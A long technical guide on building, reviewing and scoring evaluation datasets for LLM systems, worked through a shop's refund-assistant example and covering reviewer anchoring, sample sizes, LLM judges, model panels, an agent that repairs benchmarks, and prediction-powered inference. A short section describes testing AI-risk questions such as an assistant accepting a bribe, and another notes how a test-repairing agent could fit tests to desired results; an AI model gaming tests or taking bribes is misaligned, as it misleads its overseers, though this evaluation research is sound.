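5. Ask whether a real customer might send this message.
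6. Try the evaluator on a right answer in different words and on a plausible wrong one.
7. Accept, edit or delete the case, and record why.

In this example, page 9 of the policy excludes opened headphones, so the reviewer writes "No" in step 1 and notices the conflict in step 2. A reviewer who read "Yes, within 30 days" first might turn to page 1, find the 30-day limit and accept the case.

If the expected output is long, the reviewer can list the points a good answer needs instead of writing out the full answer. The reviewer can do the same for a rubric. An edited case needs another review, preferably by someone else, because the edit can introduce a new mistake.

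*Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a benchmark built in a university course. Reviewers work without seeing one another's assessments. Each must find authoritative sources that confirm the reference answer and check that no other answer is correct.

The recorded reasons show the developer what to fix. For *MIRROR* (2026), one researcher labelled 420 test items with the automated scores hidden, then reviewed the disagreements in a separate pass. Of the 42 disagreements (10% of the items), 40 occurred because a program had failed to extract the model's answer properly, one was an ambiguous case, and only one was due to a wrong label.

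A record should also name the passage that settles the answer. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of conversations with AI companions, includes the messages and reasoning behind each label for a chat reply, so anyone who doubts a label can dispute the particular step that produced it. The team also kept the claims that failed its audit so that others can check the audit. For the refund case, "deleted, see page 9" would be enough, and it would let the developer find the affected cases if page 9 changes.

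### What happens when reviewers see the answer first

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, people chose which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions and others did not.

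| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score when the people's labels are the answer key (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions strongly influenced what annotators chose, including when the screen labelled the suggestions as coming from an AI. They also made the annotators agree with one another more. So if three reviewers all approve an expected output after seeing it, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The annotators also took longer with the suggestions, although they spent some of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions had helped.

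The experiment doesn't show that people's labels got worse. The themes are subjective, and the unaided annotators disagreed a lot, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been improvements. Crowdworkers may also be easier to sway than an employee who knows the shop's policy.

Even experts can be misled by a suggested answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Their accuracy improved overall, but they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one after bad advice at a rate of about 7%. The AI's estimate influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and its influence was greater under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on it less.

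Experience also reduced mistakes in a study of tutoring decisions, but it didn't prevent most of them. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that tutors who saw a wrong label from an AI gave the wrong answer 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for crowdworkers. People who saw no suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

Measurements of how often people adopt an AI's mistakes depend on having correct answers. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), people appeared to adopt the AI's mistakes in 15.6% of trials. Excluding 23 ambiguous images out of 50 reduced this to 11.4%, and scoring the remaining images against an independent reference reduced it to 7.8%. The ambiguous images accounted for a disproportionate share of the apparent errors. The stored answer will probably influence reviewers of test cases most when a case is unclear, which is also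 when an independent opinion is most useful.

None of these experiments had people review expected outputs for a test, and the rates vary too much to predict how many errors a particular reviewer would miss. But they all found effects in the same direction, and hiding one column of a spreadsheet takes almost no effort.

### How many cases to check

If a share $p$ of the expected outputs is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ randomly chosen cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is

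$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A developer who reviews 60 cases and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below 4.9%. The table gives the corresponding upper limits for other results.

| Wrong cases found | 30 reviewed | 60 reviewed | 100 reviewed | 300 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
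| 3 | 23.9% | 12.4% | 7.6% | 2.6% |

Whether 5% is low enough depends on how close the systems are, since errors at that rate could in the worst case reverse a lead of nearly ten points. The error rate also needs to be lower as systems improve. If a system is right 99% of the time, a test with 3% wrong answers can't show where it fails. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up questions from 15 popular benchmarks in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found that leading models still failed some elementary word problems, which wrong labels had hidden.

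The limits in the table assume that the reviewer notices every error. If the reviewer notices only 80% of them, the limit for a sample of 60 with no errors found rises to about 6%. If the reviewer notices only half, it rises to nearly 10%. The sample must also be random. The first 60 cases in the file may all be about refund deadlines, and checking them would reveal little about errors in the shipping cases. A developer who reports separate scores by topic needs a random sample from each topic.

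For small datasets, reviewing every case is often simplest. If a sample of 60 from a dataset of 200 has no wrong answers, about eight of the other 140 could still be wrong.

### Why reviewing only the failures misleads

Developers tend to look first at the cases their system failed. Reviewing these finds some wrong expected outputs, but it misses those where the system made the same mistake as the generator, because those cases pass.

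System Y, the assistant that read the same outdated policy page as the generator, illustrates the problem. It passed 880 of 1,000 cases, and 100 of the expected outputs were wrong. Suppose the developer carefully reviews its 120 failures and corrects every faulty case among them. This is what happens to the 100 faulty cases:

| Y's answer | Cases | Before review | Does anyone review it? | After review |
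|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | fail | yes | pass |
| Same mistake as the expected output | 70 | pass | no | pass |
| A different mistake | 10 | fail | yes | fail |

The score rises from 88% to 90%, although Y's true score is 83%. All the corrections were right, but they made the score less accurate, because they removed only the errors that had counted against Y. With $e$ as the share of faulty cases and $m$ as the share of those on which the system repeats the stored mistake, the score after such a review is

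$$\text{true score} + e\,m$$

The score can then only be too high. Before the review, the two kinds of error at least partly offset each other.

The remedy is to review some passes as well. About 8% of Y's 880 passes are faulty, so a random sample of 60 passes would contain four or five faulty ones on average, enough to show the developer that the remaining passes need checking.

In *BioEVAL*, Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) had experts review 40 of 380 expert-written bioengineering questions: the 20 that the fewest models got right, mixed with 20 that all 21 models got right. The reviewers didn't know which group a question came from. They marked 21 of the 40 for revision or removal. Each group had only 20 questions, so they must have marked at least one that every model got right.

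### Asking a model to review

A model can read thousands of cases cheaply, but the little direct evidence available suggests that it misses many faults. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 BenchMaker questions by hand and found six faulty. An LLM judge flagged five of the 80, including three of the faulty ones. Deleting all five would have lowered the fault rate from 7.5% to 4%, but would also have removed two sound questions. With only six known faults, the judge's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

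The judge was also biased against hard questions. Yuan and colleagues had it rate questions from the MATH benchmark, all of which they assumed were sound, and it gave the harder ones lower ratings for correctness. The judge wrote longer analyses of harder questions, and longer analyses tended to come with lower ratings. When the researchers controlled for the length of the analysis, difficulty no longer had a significant effect. A developer who deletes every case that a judge rates poorly is therefore likely to lose some good hard ones.

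Models also tend to favour an answer they have already seen. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added earlier labels to the input of LLM judges. On company data with human labels, a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections and turned 10% of the right judgements into wrong ones. A model reviewer should therefore also answer the question first, in a separate call that doesn't include the expected output.

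A second call can then compare the two answers without stating which one is stored. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a check of this kind on questions for training a model. The developers had a model compare the stored answer with a common alternative, and dropped questions for three different reasons:

| Which answer meets all the conditions in the question? | Likely fault |
|---|---|
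| Only the stored one | none found |
| Only the alternative | the stored answer is wrong |
| Both | the question is underspecified |
| Neither | the question is contradictory |

This is more useful than asking whether a case is "good", because each result suggests a fix. For questions about the shop, the model also needs the policy.

Comparing results across several systems can also show which cases may be faulty. The Beam developers, for example, removed questions on which a weak model did better than a strong one. With only two models, though, such a result could also be due to luck or a real strength of the weaker model, so it is safer to have a person review the case than to delete it.

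*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses answers from many models to fit a statistical model of each system's ability and each question's difficulty, then flags questions where the answers don't fit the stored label. On one benchmark, it flagged between 2% and 15% of the questions analysed, depending on the category. However, it first sets aside questions on which all the ordinary language models gave the same answer, because these contain no pattern to analyse, so it can't detect an error that all those models share.

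### Agreement between several models

The most common way to strengthen an automated review is to use a panel of models. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Amazon on 12,726 products. Each item pairs a product description with a claimed property, such as "color: silver", and a stored label of correct, incorrect or unknown. Seven models each labeled every item with three different prompts, giving 21 votes per item. The whole check cost about $290.

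The majority agreed with the stored label on 11,310 items. An expert checked 400 of those and overturned 12 labels, all on items with split votes. The expert found no errors among the 100 unanimous items in the sample, but by the arithmetic above, the error rate for unanimous items could still be as high as 3%.

The majority disagreed with the stored label on the other 1,416 items, and experts decided each of them. They found that the stored label was wrong in 946 items, and that the panel's label was right in 786 of those. The stored label was right in 470 items, a third of those in dispute, so replacing every disputed label with the panel's would have corrected 786 labels but made 470 correct ones wrong. The panel was much better at finding doubtful labels than at replacing them. Scarinci and colleagues estimate that 97.9% of the labels were right after the experts' decisions, up from 90.5%.

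The 21 votes are worth far fewer than 21 independent opinions, because different models make many of the same mistakes. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters, $n$ votes carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Scarinci and colleagues measured $\rho = 0.36$, which gives $21/8.2 \approx 2.6$. A thousand votes with the same correlation would be worth only 2.8. Adding different models helps more than adding prompts. Three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, and one model with three prompts 89.9%.

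This was a favourable setting because every model had the description that settles each label. When models have to rely on what they learned in training, agreement can be much less informative. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented multiple-choice questions with the options in eight different orders. Each of the twelve models tested gave the same wrong answer all eight times on between 12% and 27% of the questions. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) found similarly persistent errors in answers to finance questions. In 77.7% of the consistent errors it examined, a model gave the same wrong answer to every variation of the question. Neither requiring stricter agreement nor combining different models removed these errors.

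### Does filtering by agreement remove the hard cases?

Filtering generated cases with a model seems to remove hard questions more often than easy ones, although the studies can't fully separate hard questions from faulty ones. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) had a model split maths problems into steps, and kept a problem only if the model also reached the right final answer every time it was given some of the steps already solved. This left 1,176 of 1,319 school-level problems from GSM8K, but only 773 of 1,324 from the much harder Math-Hard.

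Accuracy on Math-Hard rose from 36.6% to 46.4% after the filter removed 42% of the problems. An and colleagues attribute the rise to removing unreliable problems, not hard ones. Their figures imply an accuracy of about 23% on the removed problems, which is consistent with either explanation. But people wrote the problems and their answers, so it is unlikely that 42% were faulty. More likely, the model made more mistakes when splitting up harder problems, so the filter removed many hard problems that were sound.

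In *WildSci* (Liu, Nathani and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions that another model had written from scientific papers, and the researchers sorted the questions by how often the responses matched the expected answer. Stronger models later gave the expected answer to 95–96% of the questions on which every response had matched, and to 79–80% of those on which only a majority had. Liu and colleagues call the second group valid but harder. Its expected answers may also be wrong more often, because a stronger model that disagrees with one could be right.

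A test can also become easier because its stored answers improve. When Yuan and colleagues added BenchMaker's self-checks, the models' error rate on its hardest maths questions fell from 63% to 52%. They think wrong stored answers had made the models look worse than they were.

A rise in scores after filtering is therefore ambiguous. To find out which explanation applies, a developer can review a few dozen of the rejected cases by hand. If most are sound, the filter is removing useful questions. It is usually better to treat disagreement as a reason for human review than as a reason to reject a case. *ARCH-B* (2026) took this approach with 2,200 generated questions about architecture, using manual review for the 1,013 that no more than two of four models had answered correctly, including 147 that none had. Such a review misses questions where most models agreed with a wrong expected answer,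 so the developer should also check a random sample of the remaining questions.

### Limit testing

Researchers who re-examined Anthropic's questions on AI risk in 2024 checked them with a method they called limit testing. They gave GPT-4o mini the definition of a behavioral tendency, such as seeking power, and asked it to answer each question in the best and then the worst possible way. If the question works, the two answers should differ.

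Suppose the shop wants to know whether its assistant can be bribed. A customer offers a five-star review in return for a refund after the deadline, and the assistant can (A) accept or (B) decline. The expected output marks A as the bad choice.

| Answer when asked for the best | Answer when asked for the worst | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| B | A | the question works as intended |
| B | B | the question may be unclear, or the model refuses to choose A |
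| A | B | the answer key may be the wrong way round |

The last pattern could reveal inverted answer keys, like the two in Anthropic's collection. The researchers discarded or revised questions that failed the test. When they read these questions, they often found them confusing or mislabelled.

A question can also fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. Some models refuse to give a harmful answer even in a hypothetical case, and a weak model may not understand the tendency. Better prompts widened the range of answers by up to 35 percentage points on some topics, so an answer that doesn't change may only reflect a poor prompt. The method also isn't suited to tests of ability, because a model that doesn't know the refund deadline can't produce it by trying to give the best possible answer.

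### Checking a whole dataset against known models

Meta developed a way to check an entire test without labelling each case. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that builds tests for coding assistants from the company's own code changes. The assistant being tested receives the title and summary of a past change, along with the code as it was before that change. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, then compares the result with the change Meta's engineers made and scores it from 0 to 100. A score above a set threshold counts as a pass.

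The agent accepts a test only if the results satisfy what the team calls quality anchors. These are facts that should hold on any good test, whatever the individual answers are. The team used two:

- **Order:** if model $a$ is in a higher tier than model $b$, it has to pass at least five percentage points more tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was in the top tier for most of the tests, with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in the middle and Opus 4.5 at the bottom.
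- **Range:** every model has to pass between 10% and 85% of the tasks, because a test that is too easy or too hard can't separate good models.

A third anchor, that repeated runs should give similar scores, was available but not used here. If a test fails, the agent looks for the cause and repairs it. It first changes the search that selects tasks, then changes how the tasks are presented, then fixes any technical faults. Next it looks for defective tasks, and it changes the pass threshold only as a last resort. This order leaves until last the repairs that could most easily fit the test to the desired result. After five unsuccessful rounds, the agent rejects the test and passes it to a person. A person also reviews every test the agent accepts.

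In one case, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, which was too close to distinguish the models. The agent then replaced 81 of the 96 tasks with ones based on larger code changes, and the gap grew from 2 points to 8 (67% against 59%).

Two rules limit how far the agent can adapt a test to the anchors. It can't change the judge or the expected order of the models without evidence from outside the test, since either change could make the test pass without improving the tasks. It also sets aside about 20% of the tasks as a holdout and never uses their results to decide on a repair. The holdout is a fairly weak safeguard, because each one had only 21 to 24 usable tasks, and the agent drew a new one when a repair replaced the whole pool.

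### Tests that were broken on purpose

Shahidi and colleagues deliberately broke some tests to find out whether the anchors detect bad ones. Most of these checks reused one set of 52 tasks and varied the scoring. The last column counts the pairs of models from different tiers whose average scores were in the right order.

| Setup | Pass rates of the four models | Rejected for | Pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|
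| Normal judge | 64–73% | see below | 5 of 5 |
| Very small code changes as tasks | 91–95% | range and order | 4 of 5 |
| Each answer compared with another task's solution | 0% | range and order | 0 of 5 |
| Judge sees only the system's own account of its work | 90–96% | range | 5 of 5 |
| Judge sees the code but no expected output | 90–100% | range | 5 of 5 |
| Score based only on length | 54–65% | order | 3 of 5 |
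| Pass threshold of 10 out of 100 | 98–100% | range | 5 of 5 |

The anchors rejected every broken setup. In simulations that shuffled the model names so that no model was really better, a test passed by luck within five attempts at most 1.4% of the time.

The normal judge also failed the original anchors on this small set, because two gaps between models were under five points. It passed a looser rule that the researchers had set in advance, and the broken judges still failed that rule. A good test can therefore fail the anchors if it has too few tasks or if the chosen models are too similar.

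A bad test can also satisfy the anchors. The judge that was never shown any code ranked all the models correctly, perhaps because better models also describe their work more convincingly. Only its high pass rates revealed the problem, and with a pass threshold of exactly 94 it would have satisfied the anchors. The thresholds in Meta's accepted tests were all between 60 and 80, but only the order of repairs and human review stop the agent from setting a higher one.

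### What the expert review found

Three engineers reviewed a random sample of 30 tasks from the accepted tests, one engineer per task. They rated 15 tasks good, nine acceptable and six poor. Because the sample is small, the share of poor tasks among all the accepted tests could be from about 10% to 37%. The engineers also examined 58 verdicts by the judge and found 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong.

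In all five wrong verdicts, the judge had failed an answer for lacking details that weren't in the task description, such as particular values in the engineers' code. The anchors can't reveal this fault if every model loses the same number of points, because the models' ranking stays the same. A refund test would have the same problem if its generator always counted the day of purchase as day one. Every assistant that counted correctly would lose points, and the strongest could still rank first.

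The engineers saw the models' names and the judge's reasoning before they rated its verdicts. Such information can strongly influence people, so the judge may have been wrong more often than the engineers found.

Shahidi and colleagues call the anchors necessary but not sufficient for a valid test. But they are necessary only if the test is large enough and the assumed order of the models is right for the work being tested. Suppose Opus 4.7 were no better than Opus 4.6 at one team's tasks. An accurate test would then fail the anchor check, and the agent might keep replacing tasks until Opus 4.7 won, leaving the team with a test that confirms what it already believed.

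The strongest evidence against this worry comes from models that played no part in building the tests. On new tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% with high reasoning effort and 54.4% with low effort. But the researchers expected these results too, and GPT-5.5 was also the judge, which could have favoured it over GPT-5.4. A less expected result was that still higher effort brought no further gain.

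An early repair went wrong when the agent mistook a failed run for low ability. Opus 4.5 had scored 0% because someone entered its name incorrectly, so it never ran properly. The agent lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60 and the test passed, but the team later had to withdraw it. The team now checks that every model has run before anyone interprets its score.

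## How should generated and hand-written cases be combined?

Generated and hand-written cases can share a dataset, but each kind needs its own score. The hand-written cases usually test the decisions that matter most to a business, but they barely affect an average that includes hundreds of generated ones. To make the score on the generated cases trustworthy, people can grade a random sample of the system's replies, and a simple formula then uses those grades to correct the score for the rest.

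### What to leave to people

Pydantic's *See the eval tradeoffs before you ship* lists four sources of cases: failures seen in production, user feedback, hand-written examples of behaviour that matters, and synthetic variations of all three. The first three begin with something a person noticed or decided. If a customer asks on day 34 to return headphones that spent a week with the courier, an employee, not a generator, has to decide whether to accept them. Once the employee has decided, a generator can write the same situation for twenty other products and in the voices of twenty other customers.

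In *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (hamel.dev, 2025), Hamel Husain, who writes about LLM evaluation, describes five situations where synthetic data is misleading. The last column shows how each applies to the shop.

| Situation | Problem with generated cases | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised documents | they miss the documents' structure and quirks | a customs form for a return from abroad |
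| Languages or dialects with little training text | they are often unrealistic | a complaint in Maltese |
| Cases nobody can verify | nobody can tell whether they are realistic | whether a rattle counts as a manufacturing fault |
| High-stakes fields | they lack subtlety and rare situations | a customer whose headphone battery is swelling |
| Underrepresented groups of users | they misrepresent what these people need | a blind customer who uses a screen reader |

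The list offers practical advice without measurements, but its point about languages fits the repetitive texts that Gemini wrote in Bemba and Aymara for Xu and colleagues. Writing the case by hand only partly solves the problem in the third row. A real message makes the question realistic, but if the shop's technicians disagree about rattles, the case still has no reliable expected output.

Outside these areas, generated cases are often usable but a little easy. In *STELLAR-E*, Sordo, Du and colleagues (2026) built a generator at Deutsche Bank that needs no source documents. LLM judges gave the tested models scores that were on average 5.7% higher on its questions than on existing benchmarks in the same languages. The real questions were harder, especially for the smaller models. Adding such cases to a hand-written set therefore tends to raise the overall score even when the system hasn't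 improved.

### One format, with the origin recorded

If hand-written and generated cases follow the same schema, one program can run and score them all. The metadata should then record the origins of each case's question and expected answer separately, because one may be hand-written and the other generated.

| Field | Customer's case | Generated variation | Logged question, generated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
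| Question | "I opened them but they don't fit. Can I send them back?" | "I unsealed the earbuds last night. Is a refund still possible?" | "wheres my money" |
| Question from | customer | generator | customer |
| Answer from | employee | generator | generator |
| Based on | – | the customer's case | – |
| Review | answered without seeing the expected output | none | none |

The third case has a real question, but its expected output is as doubtful as any other generated answer. If an employee later confirms an answer, the developer can update the review field. The question's recorded origin stays the same, because confirming the answer doesn't make a generated question more typical of what customers ask.

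A program should fill in these fields. Pydantic's `generate_dataset` has the model write the metadata along with everything else, and the model may well choose "employee" if that is a permitted value.

Merging generated and hand-written cases also produces near-duplicates. Sordo and colleagues remove them by comparing the embeddings of question-and-answer pairs and discarding any pair too close to another. In a mixed dataset, the program should start with the hand-written cases and compare each generated one against those already kept, so that it keeps the hand-written case when two match. The answers are also worth comparing before deleting anything. "Can I return opened headphones?" and "Can I return unopened headphones?" are nearly identical as text but need opposite answers. If two questions mean the same thing but have different expected outputs, at least one of those outputs needs correcting.

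### Why one average hides the hard cases

Suppose the shop has 500 easy generated cases and 20 hard ones that employees wrote, and wants to know whether a new prompt is better than the old one.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 500 generated cases | 475 right (95%) | 485 right (97%) |
| 20 hand-written cases | 16 right (80%) | 8 right (40%) |
| All 520 cases | 491 right (94.4%) | 493 right (94.8%) |

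The new prompt scores higher on the overall average, although it fails 12 of the 20 hard cases and the old one fails only four. Even a prompt that failed all 20 would lose only 3.8 points on that average. Twenty cases give only a rough score (the 95% interval around a score of 80% runs from 58% to 92%), but the gap between 12 failures and four is unlikely to be luck.

If the shop needs a single number, it can weight the two scores by how common each kind of question is. For example, if a quarter of real messages resemble the hard cases, the old prompt scores $0.75 \times 95 + 0.25 \times 80 \approx 91.3\%$ and the new one about 82.8%. For cases where a mistake would be serious, such as the swelling battery, it makes more sense to require every release to pass them than to choose a weight. Pydantic also recommends comparing versions case by case over relying on "one blended average".

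A large gap between the two scores is a reason to investigate. The generated questions may be too easy, or the generator may make the same mistakes as the assistant, so that wrong replies pass. An employee can usually find out which by reading a few dozen of the replies that passed.

Cases saved from production need separate treatment for another reason. If the shop saved 20 conversations because the old prompt failed them, the old prompt will score near zero on them, and almost any alternative will look better, even one that is worse overall. These cases are useful for checking that old failures stay fixed, but they are a poor basis for choosing between the old prompt and a new one.

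### Hand-written cases as examples for the generator

Good hand-written examples improve the generated cases, but they also make the generated cases depend on them. A generator can change the facts of an example and fail to update the expected answer. If it changes "I opened them" to "they're still sealed" but keeps the expected output "No", the new case is wrong. And if the employee's original ruling was wrong, every faithful variation repeats the error.

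Variations also add less evidence than their number suggests, because a system that fails the original will often fail its variations. Suppose a generator writes 25 variations of each of the 20 hand-written cases, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula for correlated votes, the 500 variations provide about as much information as $500/(1+24\times0.3)\approx 61$ unrelated cases.

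It helps to keep some hand-written cases away from the generator and out of the assistant's prompt. If the assistant does much worse on these cases than on the rest, it may have adapted to the examples and their variations.

### Correcting machine grades with a few human ones

System Y, the invented refund assistant that reads the same outdated policy page as the generator, scored 88% on generated cases, although only 83% of its replies were right. In practice the shop would know only the 88% score. It could have an employee grade every reply, but grading thousands would be expensive. A cheaper option is prediction-powered inference (PPI), from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023). This statistical method uses a small set of trusted measurements to correct a large set of machine predictions.

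Suppose the shop runs System Y on 2,100 generated cases of the same kind, and exact match grades every reply. The developer draws 100 cases at random, and an employee grades those replies from the current policy, without seeing the expected outputs:

| | Employee: right | Employee: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match: pass | 81 | 7 |
| Exact match: fail | 2 | 10 |

The employee lowers seven grades, where System Y made the same mistake as the expected output, and raises two, where its correct reply contradicted a wrong one. If $f$ is the machine's grade and $y$ the employee's (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), the corrected score is

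$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i}_{\text{machine score on the other cases}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j)}_{\text{average correction}}$$

Exact match passes 88% of the other $N=2{,}000$ replies, and the average correction over the $n=100$ is $(2-7)/100$, or −5 points. The corrected score is 83%. Its standard error combines the uncertainty of both terms:

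$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0884}{100}+\frac{0.1056}{2000}}\approx 0.031$$

| Method | Score | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 machine grades | 88% | 0.7 points | 86.6–89.4% |
| 100 human grades | 83% | 3.8 points | 75.6–90.4% |
| Both combined | 83% | 3.1 points | 77.0–89.0% |

The machine grades alone give the narrowest interval, but it doesn't contain the true score. The combined estimate is as precise as one from about 150 human grades alone. It is still rough, because its interval includes 88%, so these 100 grades aren't even enough to show that the exact-match score was too high.

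The machine grades make the estimate depend less on which 100 cases were drawn. If those cases had happened to be slightly easy, with exact match passing 90 and the employee passing 85, the human grades alone would have given an estimate of 85%. The corrected score would still be 83%, because the machine score on the other 2,000 cases is still 88% and the correction is again −5 points.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 human grades, so generating more cases would barely reduce it. Increasing the machine-graded cases from 2,000 to 200,000 would lower the standard error only from 3.1 to 3.0 points.

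Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested the method on six datasets of machine translations in which people had scored every output. They hid most of the human scores, estimated the difference between pairs of systems, and checked the estimates against the full data. Intervals based only on an LLM judge's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The corrected intervals came close to 95% and were narrower than those from the human scores alone.

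### How much human grading the method saves

The plain formula can make matters worse if the machine grades are poor. In the refund example, once the employee changed more than about 14 of the 100 grades, the corrected score would be less precise than the human grades alone. An improved version, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the machine grades by a weight $\lambda$ in both terms. The best weight is

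$$\lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is the plain formula, and at $\lambda=0$ it ignores the machine. For System Y, the best weight is about 0.72. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human grades that such an estimate is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N_{\text{total}}}\right)}$$

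Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and machine grades, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of cases, including those that people graded. With $\rho^2 \approx 0.43$ and 2,100 cases, combining System Y's 100 human grades with the machine grades gives about the same precision as 168 human grades alone.

Published gains are of a similar size or smaller. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied PPI++ to 16,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. Adding GPT-4o mini's judgments was equivalent to having 20–25% more human choices, and other judges gave gains of up to 35%. The gain was about 50% for image classifiers and for models that predict the effects of protein mutations. In the protein experiment, the plain formula did worse than the human data alone.

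Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, for pass-or-fail grades, no unbiased correction of this kind can multiply the effective number of human grades by more than $1/(1-\rho^2)$, however many machine grades there are. If the judge's grades are right no more often than the system's answers, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the correction can at most double the effective number of human grades. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system could raise the limit to four. In their experiments, the multiplier stayed below two except when strong models judged a much weaker one.

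This limit is a problem for anyone using an older model to judge a new one. It matters less when checking a reply is much easier than writing it, for instance because the judge has the relevant paragraph of the policy.

A high rate of agreement with people doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce human grading either. If 90% of an assistant's replies are right and a judge passes 90% of all replies at random, it agrees with people on 82% of them ($0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1$), but $\rho$ is zero and the judge saves no work. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences in about 55,000 comparisons of chatbots. If both options won equally often and there were no ties, adding the judge would make 100 human grades only as informative as about 116 human grades alone. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where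 the judge will agree with people, and using the judge only there.

Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and not if it is below 0.2. The judge's scores need the correction however high the agreement is. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings on a scale, uncorrected scores produced the most false findings when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge's bias is easier to mistake for a real difference.

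Another way to correct the score is to estimate how often the judge passes right replies and how often it fails wrong ones, then work backwards from its overall pass rate. This also gives 83% for System Y. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two approaches in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and derive conditions under which PPI-style estimates are more precise.

### What the correction depends on

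**The human-graded cases must be a random sample.** Suppose the employee graded 100 of System Y's failures instead. About 17 would be correct replies that exact match had wrongly failed, and grading could not lower the score because all 100 were already marked wrong, so the "corrected" score would be $88+17=105\%$. Choosing cases as the results come in, such as by grading more where two systems look close, also breaks the usual assumption. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of the method for that situation.

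**The machine grades must not depend on the human ones.** Arawjo likens adjusting a judge's prompt after looking at the human-graded cases to cheating, because the judge then looks more accurate on those cases than on the rest. With generated cases, an especially tempting mistake is to fix the nine expected outputs that the employee contradicted before calculating the correction. Exact match and the employee then agree on all 100 cases, so the correction is zero and the score goes back to 88%, although about 180 of the other 2,000 cases still have the same kind of fault. The developer should calculate the corrected score first and fix the cases afterwards.

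**There must be enough human grades.** Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each system and treats 15 as the minimum. Gao and colleagues found that the usual significance test can produce too many false positives when the human sample is small, and that a test based on random reshuffling was more reliable. If people change none of the machine's grades, the formula treats the machine as perfect, though nearly 10% of its grades could be wrong even when a sample of 30 shows no errors. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up cases for each system, one that the machine grades too generously and one that it grades too strictly.

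**Comparing two systems usually takes more grades.** System X, the better assistant, would score 83.8% by exact match and about 89.8% after correction, so the correction puts the two systems in the right order on average. But with 100 shared questions, the margin of error on their 6.8-point difference would be about nine points if their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. The shop would need human grades on a little over 200 questions. It should use the same questions for both systems, because using different ones increased the variance of the corrected estimates by an average of 11% to 167% across Gao and colleagues' six datasets.

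The method also treats the employee's grades as the truth. If the employee misreads the policy, the corrected score inherits the mistake.

Even when all these conditions hold, 83% is System Y's score on generated questions. The method corrects the grades but doesn't change the questions. If real customers ask different questions, the corrected score may still be far from the assistant's performance in use. Boyeau and colleagues warn that the data must represent the inputs the system receives in production. In their own experiments, only the labels were synthetic, although the paper's title refers to synthetic data. The images, protein variants and chatbot prompts were real.

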